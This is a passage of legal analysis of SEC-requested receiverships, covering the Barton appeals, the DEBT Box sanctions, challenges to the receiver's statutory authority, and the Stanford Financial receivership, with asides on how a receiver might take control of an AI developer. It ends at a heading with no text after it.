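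In August 2023 the Fifth Circuit rejected the proxy and vacated the order. The trial judge had applied the lighter test from *First Financial*, although the SEC had not first won an injunction, and he had made no findings about milder remedies or the burdens of a receivership. He had also placed too many companies in the receivership. The court said any new receivership could cover only entities that had received or benefited from assets traceable to the alleged fraud. If the SEC needed time to trace the money, it could have asked for a temporary freeze.

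This received-or-benefited rule answered the question that *Netsphere* had left open. The agency has to connect each company to the money, because a securities suit against a businessman does not make everything he controls the subject of the dispute.

Barton won the appeal, but that did not return his companies to him. The Fifth Circuit immediately suspended the receiver's power to sell property but kept the receivership in place until 90 days after its ruling formally took effect, so that the trial judge could consider a new receivership.

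### Barton's second appeal

After hearing evidence, the trial judge put 54 of the SEC's 82 proposed entities into a new receivership. According to the SEC, he left out the rest for lack of evidence that they had received anything from the fraud or benefited from it. He also declined to include a company merely because it owned another company that had benefited. He froze the assets of Barton's companies that were outside the receivership, partly to allow more tracing.

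In April 2025, the Fifth Circuit upheld both orders in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Barton*. On the first condition, the judges found the investors' property faced several dangers. After the SEC sued, Barton had spent at least hundreds of thousands of dollars of traceable investor money on lawyers, credit card bills and his family, among other things. He had also bought a private plane. The hotel, the apartment complexes and the properties under development would lose value if nobody ran them well. All but one of the properties in the first receivership carried debt, and foreclosures could take millions of dollars that might otherwise go to investors.

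An asset freeze would have curbed Barton's spending, but it would not have given the hotel a new manager or protected the investors from the lenders. Under a receivership, the judge could stay the lenders' lawsuits and foreclosures while the receiver negotiated with them.

Barton proposed combining a monitor with an injunction. He would have stayed in charge but needed approval to sell property, borrow or spend above a certain amount. The Fifth Circuit admitted that the trial judge had considered monitors and freezes only separately, but it rejected the combination because Barton had already been in contempt for violating the first receivership order and had not shown why a monitor would restrain him better. That reasoning depends heavily on Barton's record. Managers who had obeyed every court order would have a much stronger case for the same arrangement, and the Fifth Circuit itself cited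 a New York case in which a monitor could approve or veto certain corporate decisions.

Barton also argued that receiving a small amount of investors' money, or holding it briefly, should not put a company into receivership. The Fifth Circuit replied that the received-or-benefited rule sets no minimum share and does not require the company to keep the money. If the company had to keep the money, a fraudster could defeat the rule by moving funds quickly. When the judges asked how much should be enough, Barton's lawyer could say only that it should be a substantial amount, a standard they found unworkable. They also noted that Barton had asked for the rule in his first appeal.

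Simple evidence was enough. An SEC accountant identified investors' deposits in bank records and followed them from account to account. The judges held that this tracing did not require an expert, and Barton's own expert had not shown that even one of the 54 entities was free of investors' money.

The rule therefore strictly limits which companies a receiver may take but does little to limit how much of each company he gets. Under *Netsphere*, a receiver may take only property in dispute, but under *Barton* a company worth $100 million could go into receivership over a few thousand dollars that passed through its account. The Fifth Circuit softened this by calling the rule a ceiling, so a judge may take less. But a judge's restraint protects a company much less than a right would.

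### Sales before a verdict

Barton appealed about thirteen times in three years while the receivership continued. The Fifth Circuit's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Barton* (2026), issued on March 25, concerned several deals, including the $6 million sale of vacant land in Dallas. Barton argued that a receiver should keep real estate as it is until the final judgment, except in an emergency. He cited the Netsphere test's preference for less drastic measures.

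The judges answered that this condition governs whether to appoint a receiver and does not limit what the receiver does afterwards. A sale only has to be in the best interest of the estate. Interest on the land was accruing at about $1,023 a day, and the sale would bring in roughly $900,000 net, so the trial judge could reasonably approve it. The court dismissed the rest of the appeal, including Barton's challenge to two of the receiver's settlements, because such orders generally cannot be appealed before the case ends. It also dismissed as moot a dispute over the sale of a 70-unit hotel, whose buyer had pulled out after Barton told it that he would soon be back in control.

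No court had yet entered a final judgment that Barton was liable for fraud. According to the SEC, the trial judge had paused the agency's civil case until the criminal case against Barton was over, but the pause did not apply to the receiver. If Barton wins at trial, he may get money back, but not the land. The narrower view has thus led courts to limit how a receivership begins, but it has protected owners much less once a receiver is in place.

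### The test applied to a solvent company

Suppose Alder Group is a solvent company with four subsidiaries. One of them, Alder Homes, raised $10 million from investors by lying about a housing project. A judge in the Fifth Circuit would first ask where the money went.

| Company | Connection to the investors' money | Could a receiver reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Alder Homes | Raised the $10 million by fraud | Yes |
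| Alder Trucks | Borrowed $200,000 of it and repaid it after three months | Yes, despite the small sum and the repayment |
| Alder Storage | Uses, rent-free, a warehouse that Homes bought with it | Yes, because it benefited |
| Alder Cement | None | No, although a judge might freeze its assets briefly if the tracing is incomplete |
| Alder Group, the parent | Owns the others but took none of the money | Probably not, if the judge follows the approach in Barton's case |

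A "yes" means only that a receiver could reach the company. The judge must still apply the three conditions, which are harder to meet because Alder Group is solvent. If the parent fires the managers of Alder Homes and sets aside $10 million for the investors, their money is safe and a receiver is not clearly necessary. If the managers stay and keep spending while contractors sue over half-built houses, the case for a receiver over Alder Homes is strong. Even then, an order to set aside $200,000 would probably be enough for Alder Trucks.

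The third condition would also apply differently. In Barton's case, the Fifth Circuit thought the only real burdens fell on Barton, but a receivership over a healthy group could harm employees, lenders and shareholders who had nothing to do with the fraud.

The result changes if Alder Homes paid its parent a $1 million dividend out of the investors' money. The parent has then received tainted funds, so the whole company becomes eligible for receivership. Its receiver would hold its shares in every subsidiary and could presumably use them to replace the directors of Alder Cement, which received none of the money. A careful judge could avoid this by freezing $1 million and leaving the parent out of receivership, but the received-or-benefited rule would not require this.

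Suppose Alder Cement is poisoning a river. The rule still would not bring the company into the receivership, because the pollution has no connection to the investors' money. The neighbors may well have a strong claim for an injunction, but under *Netsphere* a receiver must protect someone's interest in property that the lawsuit is about, and a danger, however serious, does not create such an interest. An AI developer accused only of endangering the public would be in much the same position.

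### The DEBT Box error

The three conditions protect a company only if the judge knows the facts. When the SEC asks for an ex parte order, nobody is there to dispute its account. A Utah case shows how badly this can go wrong.

DEBT Box was the trade name of Digital Licensing Inc., a cryptocurrency business. The SEC alleged that the project had defrauded investors of nearly $50 million (Fortune, 2023). On July 26, 2023, the agency filed a sealed complaint against 18 defendants and, without notifying them, asked for a temporary restraining order, an asset freeze and a receiver. Chief Judge Robert Shelby of the District of Utah recounts what followed in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Digital Licensing Inc* (2024).

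At the July 28 hearing, Shelby was ready to deny the SEC's request. The SEC had argued for a relaxed legal test and had not tried to show that irreparable harm was likely. Its lawyer, Michael Welsh, then told him that the defendants had closed about 33 bank accounts in the previous 48 hours and were moving assets overseas. Shelby considered the closures the most important evidence of irreparable harm. He froze the defendants' assets and appointed a receiver over DEBT Box and its affiliates.

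No account had closed in those 48 hours. The SEC's accountant had identified 24 closed accounts, and the defendants showed that banks had closed at least half of them. The SEC had also said that one defendant, iX Global, closed its American accounts in June and removed more than $720,000. But the bank had closed them, and iX Global had deposited the money in a Utah credit union, as records already in the SEC's possession showed. The last transfer to the United Arab Emirates that the SEC could identify was in December 2022, seven months before the hearing. The SEC had accused the defendants of blocking its investigators from their social media pages, although its investigation was covert and it had no evidence that the defendants knew about it.

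Shelby renewed the restraining order five times. The defendants first challenged it on September 12. On October 6, Shelby dissolved the order and the freeze and ended the receivership, subject to a transition period. On November 30, he ordered the SEC to explain why he should not punish it. The agency admitted to inaccurate statements but denied bad faith, according to *Overreach and Misrepresentation* (2024), an account of the case by the law firm Ballard Spahr. The SEC's enforcement director, Gurbir Grewal, apologized to the court.

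On March 18, 2024, Shelby found that the SEC had acted in bad faith in obtaining and defending the restraining order. He called its conduct "a gross abuse of the power entrusted to it by Congress" and ordered it to pay the legal fees and costs arising from the restraining order and the receivership. The District of Utah's fee order in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Digital Licensing Inc* (2024), dated May 28, contains eight awards totaling $1,821,824.11, including $746,941.86 for the receiver.

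One case cannot show how often agencies mislead judges, and Shelby expressed no opinion on whether DEBT Box had defrauded anyone. The case also does not directly support limiting receivers to property tied to a wrong. The SEC had accused DEBT Box itself of the fraud, so the received-or-benefited rule would probably have let a receiver take at least the main company. The problem was the evidence of urgency. Shelby asked the right questions and insisted on the stricter legal test, yet he still kept a company in receivership for ten weeks based on false statements.

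A company put into receivership by an honest mistake may be worse off than DEBT Box. The Fifth Circuit explained in *Netsphere* that the costs of an improper receivership ordinarily come out of the property the receiver held, unless there is convincing evidence of bad faith or similar misconduct. DEBT Box and the other defendants had that evidence, but they recovered only legal fees and costs, and nothing for business they lost while the orders were in force.

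## The case that Congress never granted this power

The most sceptical critics start from the fact that, outside special areas such as investment companies, no securities statute expressly authorises a judge to appoint a receiver at the SEC's request. They made their fullest case when Timothy Barton asked the Supreme Court to review the receivership over 54 of his companies.

In his October 2025 petition, Barton asked whether the words "equitable relief" in section 21(d)(5) allow a judge to seize every company that benefited "to the slightest degree" from his alleged wrongdoing, and so leave him unable to pay for his defense in a parallel criminal trial. SCOTUSblog's *Barton v. Securities and Exchange Commission* reproduces the question.

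Ten outside briefs supported him, including those of Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton, several Republicans in Congress and the activist group Project Veritas. The Open-Source AI Foundation (2025) also filed a brief, which compared receiverships to secret software but did not discuss putting an AI developer into receivership. One lawyer, Paul Rossi, filed seven of the ten, so they contain less independent legal analysis than their number suggests.

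Barton's supporters went further than he did. In *Reply Brief for the Petitioner*, Barton (2026) denied that he was challenging the SEC's authority to seek receivers in general. He argued only that Congress must clearly authorize a receivership "of this scope". The New Civil Liberties Alliance, a nonprofit law firm that fights the power of federal agencies, argued in November 2025 that no statute lets judges appoint the powerful receivers that the SEC now routinely obtains.

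### General words and whole companies

The critics' main argument is based on the rule from *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) that an agency claiming a power of vast economic and political significance must point to clear authorization from Congress. In that case, the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency could not use a general provision of the Clean Air Act to shift the country's electricity generation away from coal.

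Four Republican members of the House applied this rule to receivers. In *Brief of Amici Curiae United States Congressional Representatives*, Mace, Weber and colleagues (2025) accept that section 21(d)(5) lets a judge return investors' money, but deny that it lets a judge run entire businesses before anyone has proved a violation. They read the phrase "for the benefit of investors" as limiting judges to giving back what the wrongdoer took.

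Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, made a more careful version of the argument in *Brief for U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis as Amicus Curiae* (2025). She compared section 21(d)(5) with the forfeiture statutes, which let the government take property connected with crimes. Those statutes typically name the offenses, define the property and set out procedures, and many allow for mercy "in the interest of justice". Section 21(d)(5) applies to any violation of the securities laws, and it does not specify which kinds of property it covers or how closely the property must be connected to the violation. She concluded that Congress had not decided these questions, and that judges should not answer them in a way that raises constitutional doubts.

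On the merits, the SEC replied that Congress has repeatedly recognized receiverships in "clear and express" terms. It added that Barton had cited no authority for limiting them whenever a criminal defendant wants to use company money to pay lawyers. Barton answered that Congress's recognition of receiverships in general does not authorize one this broad.

The SEC's reply that general words can cover receivers is convincing, given how the Supreme Court read "equitable relief" in *Liu*. Mace and colleagues claim that traditional equity had no open-ended receivership that collects income and distributes proceeds, but nineteenth-century judges had receivers run railroads for years. They also cite *Liu* to argue that disgorgement may not exceed the victims' losses, which is hard to reconcile with *Sripetch*, under which the SEC need not prove that investors lost anything.

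The reply is much weaker on scope. According to Barton, the judge took companies worth tens of millions of dollars over benefits worth thousands. Barton himself asked for the received-or-benefited rule, which is a good reason not to let him complain about it, but his request does not show that Congress authorized the result.

*Sripetch* also weakened the demand for a clear statement, because the U.S. Supreme Court did not ask for one when it interpreted the SEC's remedies. The critics can fairly respond that Congress had by then named disgorgement in a separate provision and has passed no matching provision for receivers. But Justice Thomas argued in his concurrence that equity historically supplied remedies where the law offered none, so a statute that spells out a remedy suggests that the remedy is not equitable. If he is right, one would expect section 21(d)(5) to omit the word "receiver".

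The SEC also replied, on procedural grounds, that Barton's appeal briefs had not mentioned the section apart from one citation in a statement of jurisdiction. Barton said this did not matter because everyone knows that the SEC's authority comes from it. The SEC had the stronger argument, since Barton had disputed when a receiver is justified and which companies a receiver may take, not what the statute permits. But the SEC's reply works only against Barton, because a company that raised the argument in the trial court would be entitled to an answer on the merits.

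### The receiver as an officer of the United States

The Alliance's own argument concerns the Appointments Clause of the Constitution, under which the President appoints officers of the United States with the Senate's consent. For "inferior" officers, Congress may "by Law" give the appointment to the President alone, the heads of departments or the courts. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the SEC's in-house judges were officers and that the agency's staff could not appoint them.

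The New Civil Liberties Alliance argues that Barton's receiver also had enough authority to be an inferior officer. The order let him run and sell companies, hire lawyers, issue subpoenas, investigate, and bring and settle lawsuits. He could also waive the companies' attorney-client privilege, the right to keep communications with their lawyers secret. If he was an officer, a judge could appoint him only under a statute that gives judges that power.

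Congress has expressly authorized federal judges to appoint magistrate judges, clerks, court reporters and the criers who announce court sessions, as well as receivers in certain government debt-collection cases. In 1935, a year after it passed the Securities Exchange Act, Congress let courts appoint the SEC as receiver in cases under a law on utility holding companies. The Alliance contrasts these provisions with the general wording of section 21(d)(5). It reads section 754, on property in other districts, as a rule for receivers whom a judge has already appointed under another law.

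The Alliance uses *Wencke*, one of the SEC's best precedents, against the agency. The Ninth Circuit remarked in that case that the power does not in the first instance depend on a statute, and the Alliance reads this as an admission that the "Law" required by the Appointments Clause is missing. If the Alliance is right, residual authority cannot support such a receiver.

The SEC does not answer this argument in its brief. That is not much of a concession, because Barton did not raise the Appointments Clause in the question presented, and the Supreme Court rarely decides a point that only an outside supporter has raised.

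If a case did raise the argument, the government would have good replies. The Supreme Court has accepted court-appointed receivers since the nineteenth century without treating them as improperly appointed officers. Under *Lucia*, an officer must also hold a continuing position established by law, whereas a receiver's job ends with the case. And many of a receiver's powers belong to the company. When he sells its land or waives its privilege, he does what its directors could have done before his appointment. The power to issue subpoenas fits this explanation less well, although private litigants use subpoenas too. The argument therefore looks unlikely to succeed against an ordinary receiver, but no court in Barton's case decided it.

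The objection would be stronger against a receiver over an AI developer. A receiver who withholds a profitable model because it endangers the public is making a judgment that people normally expect from a government official, not an owner. Congress could remove the objection with one sentence authorizing the appointment, and the CFTC's statute already contains language close to that.

The Alliance also accuses the SEC of running a "shadow" bankruptcy system. The Constitution lets Congress write uniform bankruptcy laws, and under the Bankruptcy Code shareholders are generally paid after everyone else. The Alliance says the SEC dislikes that ranking and uses receiverships to avoid it. Barton's receivership order halted bankruptcy cases involving the receivership property. This complaint is strong when a company is insolvent and its creditors are competing with defrauded investors, but much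 weaker when the company can pay everyone in full.

### Money for a criminal defense

The Sixth Amendment gives a criminal defendant the right to a lawyer, including a lawyer of his choice if he can afford one. Barton was under indictment for fraud when the judge put his companies into receivership. He argued that losing them left him unable to pay for his defense.

Barton's best precedent is *Luis v. United States* (2016). The government had charged Sila Luis with health-care fraud and obtained a freeze on assets unconnected to the alleged crime. Five justices, in two opinions, held that the freeze violated her right to hire a lawyer with her own untainted money. Barton argued that seizing a whole company because it had benefited slightly from tainted money came close enough to being unconstitutional that Congress should have to authorize it clearly, though he did not claim that *Luis* decided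 his case.

The SEC answered on the merits with two 1989 decisions. In *Caplin & Drysdale*, the Supreme Court held that a defendant has no right to pay his lawyer with someone else's money. In *Monsanto*, the Court allowed the government to freeze property before trial if there was probable cause to believe the property was forfeitable. The SEC said the receivership covered only companies that had received or benefited from investors' money, and none of Barton's personal assets. It added that he had never shown he needed the companies' money for lawyers or asked the judge to release a specific amount.

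Barton disputed the facts as well as the law. He said the receivership included his only home, and that the judge had ignored his request to set money aside for his defense. He also pointed out that the law behind both 1989 decisions covered only the proceeds of a crime and property that came from them, not a business that had merely benefited from them.

On this last point Barton was right. If a valuable company once received a small sum of investors' money, most of its value is not tainted in any ordinary sense. The SEC's strongest answer is that the company is legally separate from its owner, and the Court in *Luis* did not consider whether a defendant may spend a separate company's assets on his own defense. Even if a defendant may do so, the judge could leave the receiver in place and release a reasonable sum for lawyers, as the SEC agreed judges may do.

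The SEC's procedural reply is weaker here than on the statutory question, which Barton never raised. His appeal brief did not cite the Sixth Amendment, but a separate section argued that the judge should have let him use receivership money for his civil and criminal defense. The SEC acknowledged that he had "briefly argued" this.

The Sixth Amendment applies only in criminal cases, so for an AI developer the argument would matter mainly if prosecutors had also charged the company or its executives. The receiver might then control the money for the company's defense and, under an order like Barton's, could waive the company's attorney-client privilege.

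### The Supreme Court's refusal

The SEC at first waived its right to answer Barton's petition. The Supreme Court asked for a response on November 25, 2025, which usually means at least one justice wanted a closer look. According to the Court's docket, the justices denied review on March 30, 2026, and rehearing on May 26.

Neither denial settles who is right. Four of the nine justices must vote to accept a case, and the Court turns down most petitions without giving reasons, often because the case is poorly suited to deciding the question. Barton's case was poorly suited to deciding the statutory question, and he conceded that the appeals courts are not divided, which removed one of the main reasons the justices take a case.

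Barton explained the lack of disagreement by saying that few people could pay for an appeal after losing everything to a receiver, so a conflict might never develop. The SEC replied that Barton himself had appealed, and had won once, and that other defendants had challenged receiverships too. His many appeals make his claim hard to accept in its strong form, but they don't show how many people gave up because they had no money.

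### A much larger company

A court that took the clear-statement argument seriously would have more reason to apply it to a leading AI developer than to Barton's land companies, because the rule in *West Virginia* depends on economic and political significance. A dispute over a hotel and some apartment complexes has little of that significance, but control of a company whose models millions of people use could affect national security, employment and the course of a major industry.

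Two more Republican House members, Luna and Boebert (2026), come closest to describing this problem. Their *Brief of Amici Curiae of United States Congress Members* distinguishes preserving assets from displacing the people who run an enterprise. They argue that displacement can leave workers without jobs and suppliers unpaid, even though neither group had a chance to be heard. They conclude that remedies with effects on the scale of legislation need authorization from Congress. The Court did not accept the brief for filing. Their claim that the appeals courts use differing standards is hard to reconcile with Barton's concession, but their point about scale doesn't depend on that claim.

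If a judge accepted this argument, section 21(d)(5) would not be enough to place a whole AI developer in custody. A judge who found the statute's general words too vague would also be unlikely to rely on residual authority, which has no statutory text behind it. The SEC could still ask for an injunction, an asset freeze or a monitor, and perhaps for a receiver over one subsidiary or account that held the proceeds of a fraud. The CFTC's statute mentions temporary receivers, but even that might not be enough, because a court could doubt that Congress meant them to decide which AI models the public may use.

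Congress's treatment of large financial institutions supports the critics. When it wanted a way to take control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, it passed a detailed statute in 2008 that let their regulator appoint itself conservator or receiver. The railroad receiverships are the best evidence on the other side, because judges took over some of the largest and most politically important companies of their time without clear statutory authority. But those railroads were generally insolvent, so their receiverships are a weaker precedent for a regulator that wants to remove the managers of a healthy company against its will.

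The SEC could also argue that *West Virginia* limits agencies that make rules for a whole industry, not judges who decide one case on evidence. No court has settled whether that difference matters for receivers. An AI developer would be well placed to get a ruling, because its shareholders could pay for an immediate appeal even if the receiver controlled the company's money.

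## How the Stanford Financial takeover worked, 2009 to 2026

In February 2009, a federal judge in Dallas put the Texas financier Robert Allen Stanford's entire group of more than 100 companies, with over 3,000 employees, into receivership. The receivership is one of the largest the SEC has obtained over an operating business, and it was still unfinished in 2026. It provides the fullest record of any SEC case of how quickly a receiver can take over a large group against its owner's wishes, how much of the group he can take control of, and how long he may stay.

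The group's main product was the certificate of deposit (CD), a loan that a customer makes to a bank for a fixed period in return for interest. Stanford International Bank, on the Caribbean island of Antigua, issued the CDs, and Stanford's U.S. brokers sold more of them than his brokers in any other country. About 21,500 people held $7.2 billion of CDs when the group collapsed. The federal scheme for customers of failed brokerages did not cover their losses because they had lent their money to a foreign bank rather than leaving it with the brokerage.

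### The order of February 16, 2009

The SEC filed its complaint on February 16. The same day, without hearing from Stanford, the judge signed the receivership order and appointed Ralph Janvey, a Dallas lawyer, as receiver. The SEC had alleged "a massive, ongoing fraud" and asked the court to take custody of the companies and hand control to a court officer, as Judge Patrick Higginbotham (2019) recounted in *Zacarias*.

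The order covered the assets and records of the defendants and of every entity they owned or controlled, according to *Report of the Receiver Dated April 23, 2009* (Janvey, 2009). Stanford directly or indirectly owned the whole group, so the order covered all of it without a list of its members, which nobody outside the group could have written. By late April, Janvey had identified about 140 entities and had found in the files more than 100 other names that might belong to the group.

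A Texas judge would have more trouble signing the same order today. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit threw out a receivership order covering every company that Timothy Barton controlled, because the SEC had not traced investors' money to each of them. Most of the Stanford companies were funded by CD sales and would probably have met that test eventually. But the group kept its books in about 200 separate accounting systems, and Janvey was still tracing the money two months after the takeover. Under the current rule, a judge might have to freeze the outlying companies' assets and add those companies to the receivership as the tracing continued.

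In March 2010 the SEC and Janvey asked the judge to adopt a revised order. The draft in Janvey's *Appendix to Reply in Support of Joint Motion* (2010) shows how much control such an order can give. It put the group's computers, hard drives and servers into the receivership estate along with its money and land, and gave the court the companies' legal privileges, including attorney-client privilege. Under the draft, Janvey could hire managers and experts, and keep or remove any officer, director, employee or contractor. He could enter any building, with federal marshals if necessary, and open the defendants' mail. The defendants and their staff had to surrender keys and passwords and bring assets and records held abroad to the United States. Janvey did not have to post a bond, and he was liable for losses only if he acted with gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing.

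The original order had already required Janvey to give the SEC and other agencies whatever information they wanted for their investigations. He reported that his team spent a great deal of time answering requests from the SEC, the FBI and the Justice Department. An order like this gives the regulator inside access to a company that it would otherwise have to investigate from outside.

Much of Janvey's draft would suit an AI developer, since model weights are password-protected computer files. The main gap is that it had no instructions for companies that rent out computing power, though it had detailed ones for banks and brokers on freezing accounts and handing over records. A judge who wanted custody of an AI developer would need to add instructions for its cloud providers.

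### The first weeks

On February 17, Janvey's teams took over the group's control centers in Houston, Memphis and Tupelo, Mississippi, with SEC staff and federal marshals. They changed the locks and security codes, photographed or filmed the premises and posted guards where they thought it necessary. Over the next several days they closed 32 more offices in 29 American cities, four in Mexico and one on St. Croix. They served the court's orders on more than 120 companies and individuals, and told about 240 banks and bank branches to stop electronic transfers. They also filed notices in 30 federal courts to extend Janvey's control beyond his home district.

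Other specialists locked down the email system, copied about 500 hard drives and other devices, and secured more than 60 terabytes of data.

Janvey therefore had the main offices within a day and most of the others within about a week, but he needed much longer to find out what he had taken over. Stanford seemed to have arranged the business so that only a handful of people understood how money moved through it, and the organization charts contradicted one another. The accounts were even less reliable. In 2008 Stanford's companies bought land in Antigua for $63.5 million and within months valued it at about $3.2 billion. The balance sheets of 62 companies listed assets of $10.6 billion, but Janvey's accountants suspected that nearly everything except the cash was worth far less than stated. On April 22 the estate had $66.5 million in its bank account, less than one cent for each dollar Stanford's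 bank owed to CD holders, after spending $15.8 million on salaries, insurance, office closures and other expenses.

Janvey could not tell which employees had taken part in the fraud. After many interviews, he kept some of the staff, mainly in Houston, from departments such as accounting, information technology and brokerage operations. He asked most of the others to wait while his team worked out whether any of the businesses could survive.

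Almost none of Stanford's American companies could support themselves without the bank's CDs. In 2008 the main brokerage earned $95 million, or 39 percent of its revenue, from commissions on the CDs, and it relied on CD money for new capital as well. On March 6, less than three weeks after taking over the headquarters, Janvey, the receiver, dismissed more than 1,000 of the roughly 1,200 American employees and decided to close 36 offices permanently. A receiver over an AI developer could also doubt whom to trust, but he would find it harder to dismiss employees, because the ones he distrusted might be the only people who knew how to secure the systems.

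The freeze also affected customers who had nothing to do with the CDs. The brokerage held about 50,000 accounts, and the securities in them belonged to the customers. Janvey defended the freeze by saying that some accounts belonged to suspects or held payments from the fraud, and that he could not yet tell which ones. Account holders and brokers filed more than 40 motions to intervene or for similar relief.

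The receiver released the accounts in stages, with the judge's approval. About 12,600 accounts worth less than $250,000 came first, and he released another 16,000 a week later. About 4,000 more either showed certain kinds of CD activity or belonged to people connected with Stanford, and their owners had to apply individually. Another 18,000 were inactive. By April 22, nine weeks after the takeover, customers had moved 20,840 accounts to other firms. That was quick for a review of this size, but thousands of people were unable to move savings that were plainly theirs for weeks during a financial crisis.

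### Rival authorities abroad

Foreign governments acted almost as fast as Janvey did. Venezuelan officials seized Stanford's bank in their country on February 18. The next day, Antigua's financial regulator put two employees of a British accounting firm, Nigel Hamilton-Smith and Peter Wastell, in charge of Stanford International Bank. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money from a separate Stanford company, the Bank of Antigua, and the regional central bank took control of it on February 20. Regulators in Panama took over the Stanford bank there, while Mexican authorities seized customers' brokerage accounts and distributed the assets themselves.

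The bank at the center of the alleged fraud had two rival sets of managers within four days of the American order. Janvey had a strong argument that the American case should come first, because Americans had run the bank from the United States, most of its assets were outside Antigua, and Antiguan law restricted it from serving Antiguans. But when he asked to take part in the Antiguan proceedings, the court there ruled on April 7 that the American order had no effect in Antigua. Ten days later the court put the bank into liquidation and appointed Hamilton-Smith and Wastell as liquidators.

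The dispute spread to Canada, where the two men, without telling Janvey, persuaded a court official in Montreal to recognize them. Janvey also received information suggesting that their representatives had copied the bank's servers there, sent the copies to Antigua and wiped the originals. A receiver who loses the only copy of a bank's records may still be able to get them back through a court order or an agreement. An AI developer's receiver would be in a worse position if someone sent a copy of the model weights abroad, because whoever held the copy could use it or copy it again during the legal dispute.

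More than $300 million in foreign bank accounts was also at stake, several times what Janvey had in hand. The two sides kept competing for assets for years before agreeing on a cross-border protocol in 2013. By then the first liquidators had been removed, and the Antiguan estate eventually paid $3.2 million in related costs.

The Antiguan estate has returned little to investors. Stanford International Bank's *Update to Creditors* (2026), dated June 23, reports that the estate had taken in $295.8 million by the end of March, including about $99.5 million from the United Kingdom and $64.9 million from the sale of two islands. The liquidators had spent $148.7 million, or half of what they collected, mostly on lawyers and their own fees and expenses. Creditors had been allotted three distributions totaling about $133 million, or 2.6 percent of their claims. Some of the expense must come from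 having two estates for one bank, each with its own lawyers and claims process, though the published accounts do not list that cost separately.

### Recovering money from investors, brokers and banks

The assets Janvey seized in 2009 could not have repaid the CD holders, so he went after people who had received Stanford's money before the collapse. These clawback suits rest on the idea that the operators of a fraud pay early investors and salespeople with money that belongs to later victims. By April 2009 Janvey had sued brokers for more than $40 million they had earned selling CDs. He estimated that he could seek around $300 million more from people who had cashed in CDs or collected interest in the final year. He also wrote to politicians who had accepted Stanford's donations, and 15 of them returned a total of $72,300.

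Some clawback suits lasted more than a decade. Janvey sued entities controlled by the investor Gary Magness, and one question was whether they had properly investigated their suspicions about the bank. The Fifth Circuit refused them another jury trial because no reasonable jury could find in their favor on that point, according to The Texas Lawbook, a legal news site. The Magness entities also had claims against the estate, and Janvey did not settle that dispute until November 2025.

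Banks supplied most of the money Janvey has recovered. He and investors accused several of them of helping the scheme while handling its accounts. The Stanford Financial Group Examiner (2026), an independent officer the judge appointed in April 2009, records five settlements that the court approved in 2023. Toronto-Dominion Bank agreed to pay $1.205 billion, a Swiss subsidiary of Société Générale $157 million, Trustmark and Independent Bank $100 million each, and HSBC $40 million, which together make up about 57 percent of the total recovered. The lawyers in the Toronto-Dominion case were entitled to about $300 million under their agreement with the investors' committee, but accepted $100 million after Janvey and the examiner asked them to take less.

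Stanford delayed payments to his victims by appealing the settlements from prison, though the appeals did not win back any control of his companies. A court had convicted him of numerous federal crimes and sentenced him to 110 years, according to the *Application to Vacate Extension of Time* (2023), which Janvey and the investors' committee filed in the Supreme Court. The trial judge described one of the appeals as not in good faith. Three of the banks owed $1.345 billion but did not have to pay while Stanford could still ask the Supreme Court for review. Janvey filed the first schedule for paying out the banks' money in November 2024, about 20 months after he had announced the settlements.

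### Bar orders

A bank in this position can face claims from the receiver, the investors' committee and thousands of individual investors in several courts. It has little reason to settle with the receiver for a large sum if everyone else can still sue it afterward. A bar order removes that risk by permanently forbidding the others to sue the bank over the same fraud.

The Independent Bank settlement is a typical example. Janvey and the committee filed it in March 2023, and investors had until July 18 to object. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas entered its *Final Bar Order* (2023) on August 8, the date it had set for the hearing. Investors who missed the deadline could no longer object, but they kept their right to a share of the settlement through the claims process.

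*Zacarias* is the leading decision on whether a judge may bar other lawsuits against defendants who settle. Two insurance brokers, Willis and BMB, had agreed to pay about $133 million if the court barred other lawsuits against them. Some investors who had already filed their own suits objected. Higginbotham wrote for the majority that the bar was lawful because the objectors had lost money in the same fraud as everyone else and could claim through the receivership. In a passage quoted by 600 Camp, a legal blog, he accused them of asking to "jump the queue" ahead of the other victims.

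In dissent, Judge Don Willett agreed that the settlement was useful but thought the trial judge had no jurisdiction to bar the suits. Janvey could bring only the Stanford companies' claims, so in Willett's view he could not give away investors' claims in return for a payment to the estate. Willett was right that the investors owned their claims. The majority's practical answer is that if each investor could refuse to be bound, the brokers would pay less or not settle at all, and the investors who could not afford their own lawyers would probably suffer most.

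The Fifth Circuit had limited such deals earlier in 2019. Lloyd's of London and other insurers had agreed to pay $65 million to end all claims under policies that covered Stanford's companies and their managers. A panel ruled that the trial judge lacked authority to approve the deal, partly because it ended the managers' claims to the insurance money and gave them nothing in exchange. Janvey and the insurers asked for a rehearing, and The Texas Lawbook reported his complaint that the judges had repeatedly accused him of improper motives. Together with *Zacarias*, the ruling means that a judge's approval of a settlement is much more likely to survive an appeal when the people whose lawsuits it blocks share in the money.

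That limit could matter to people harmed by an AI system. If the developer's receiver settled with a cloud provider or a major investor, a judge might bar the victims from suing that company. The judge would have a weaker basis for the bar if the receivership was set up to repay shareholders and the victims had no claim on the money.

The Supreme Court has since given the dissent some support. In *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), it held that a bankruptcy judge may not approve a reorganization plan that releases claims against people who are not bankrupt unless the holders of those claims consent. The decision interpreted the Bankruptcy Code, which does not govern receiverships, but the objection to giving away other people's claims is the same. On January 12, 2026, the justices declined to hear a case about bar orders in receiverships. It was probably *Ovation Fund Management II v. Nossaman*,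 which Chicago Title's *Brief in Opposition* (2025) had urged them to refuse. *Ovation* came from the Ninth Circuit and did not involve Stanford.

Bar orders are also less reliable abroad. The Swiss bank's $157 million settlement included a bar that covered the Antiguan liquidators, who appealed. According to Law360, the Fifth Circuit found that bar inappropriate. The liquidators are now pursuing a claim worth about $700 million in Geneva against Union Bancaire Privée, which has since merged with the Swiss bank. The Geneva court must first decide whether the liquidators have the right to sue there and whether the American settlement already disposed of the claim.

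### The results after seventeen years

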